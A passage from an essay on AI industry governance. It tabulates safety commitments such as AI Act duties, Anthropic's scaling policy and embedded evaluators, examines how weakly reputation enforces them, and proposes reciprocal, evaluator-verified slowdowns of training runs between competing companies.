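| AI Act duties already in force | EU lawmakers | The legislative process, and companies that have paid to comply |
| AI Act duties still to come | EU lawmakers | The legislative process |
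| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Reputation, the evaluators' reports and competitors' example |
| White House accord | Each signatory | Reputation and the possibility of legislation |

Reputation has some influence on companies. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This claim serves his interests, since it is his argument for staying in the race. Reputation also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, perhaps because a pause could do the company far more harm than disappointing a few recruits.

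Pledges would restrain companies more if each company's next step depended on a competitor's matching step. Anthropic made its commitment unconditionally, so when OpenAI offered less, Anthropic's only way to punish OpenAI was to remove Anthropic's own evaluators, which would have made Anthropic less safe.

A slower pace of development is better suited to an exchange. Each company could delay its next large training run by a month, and delay the following one only if evaluators confirmed that the other company had waited. Either could quickly return to its normal pace, so neither would risk much by going first. But such a deal between competitors could be illegal, so governments would probably have to authorise it beforehand.
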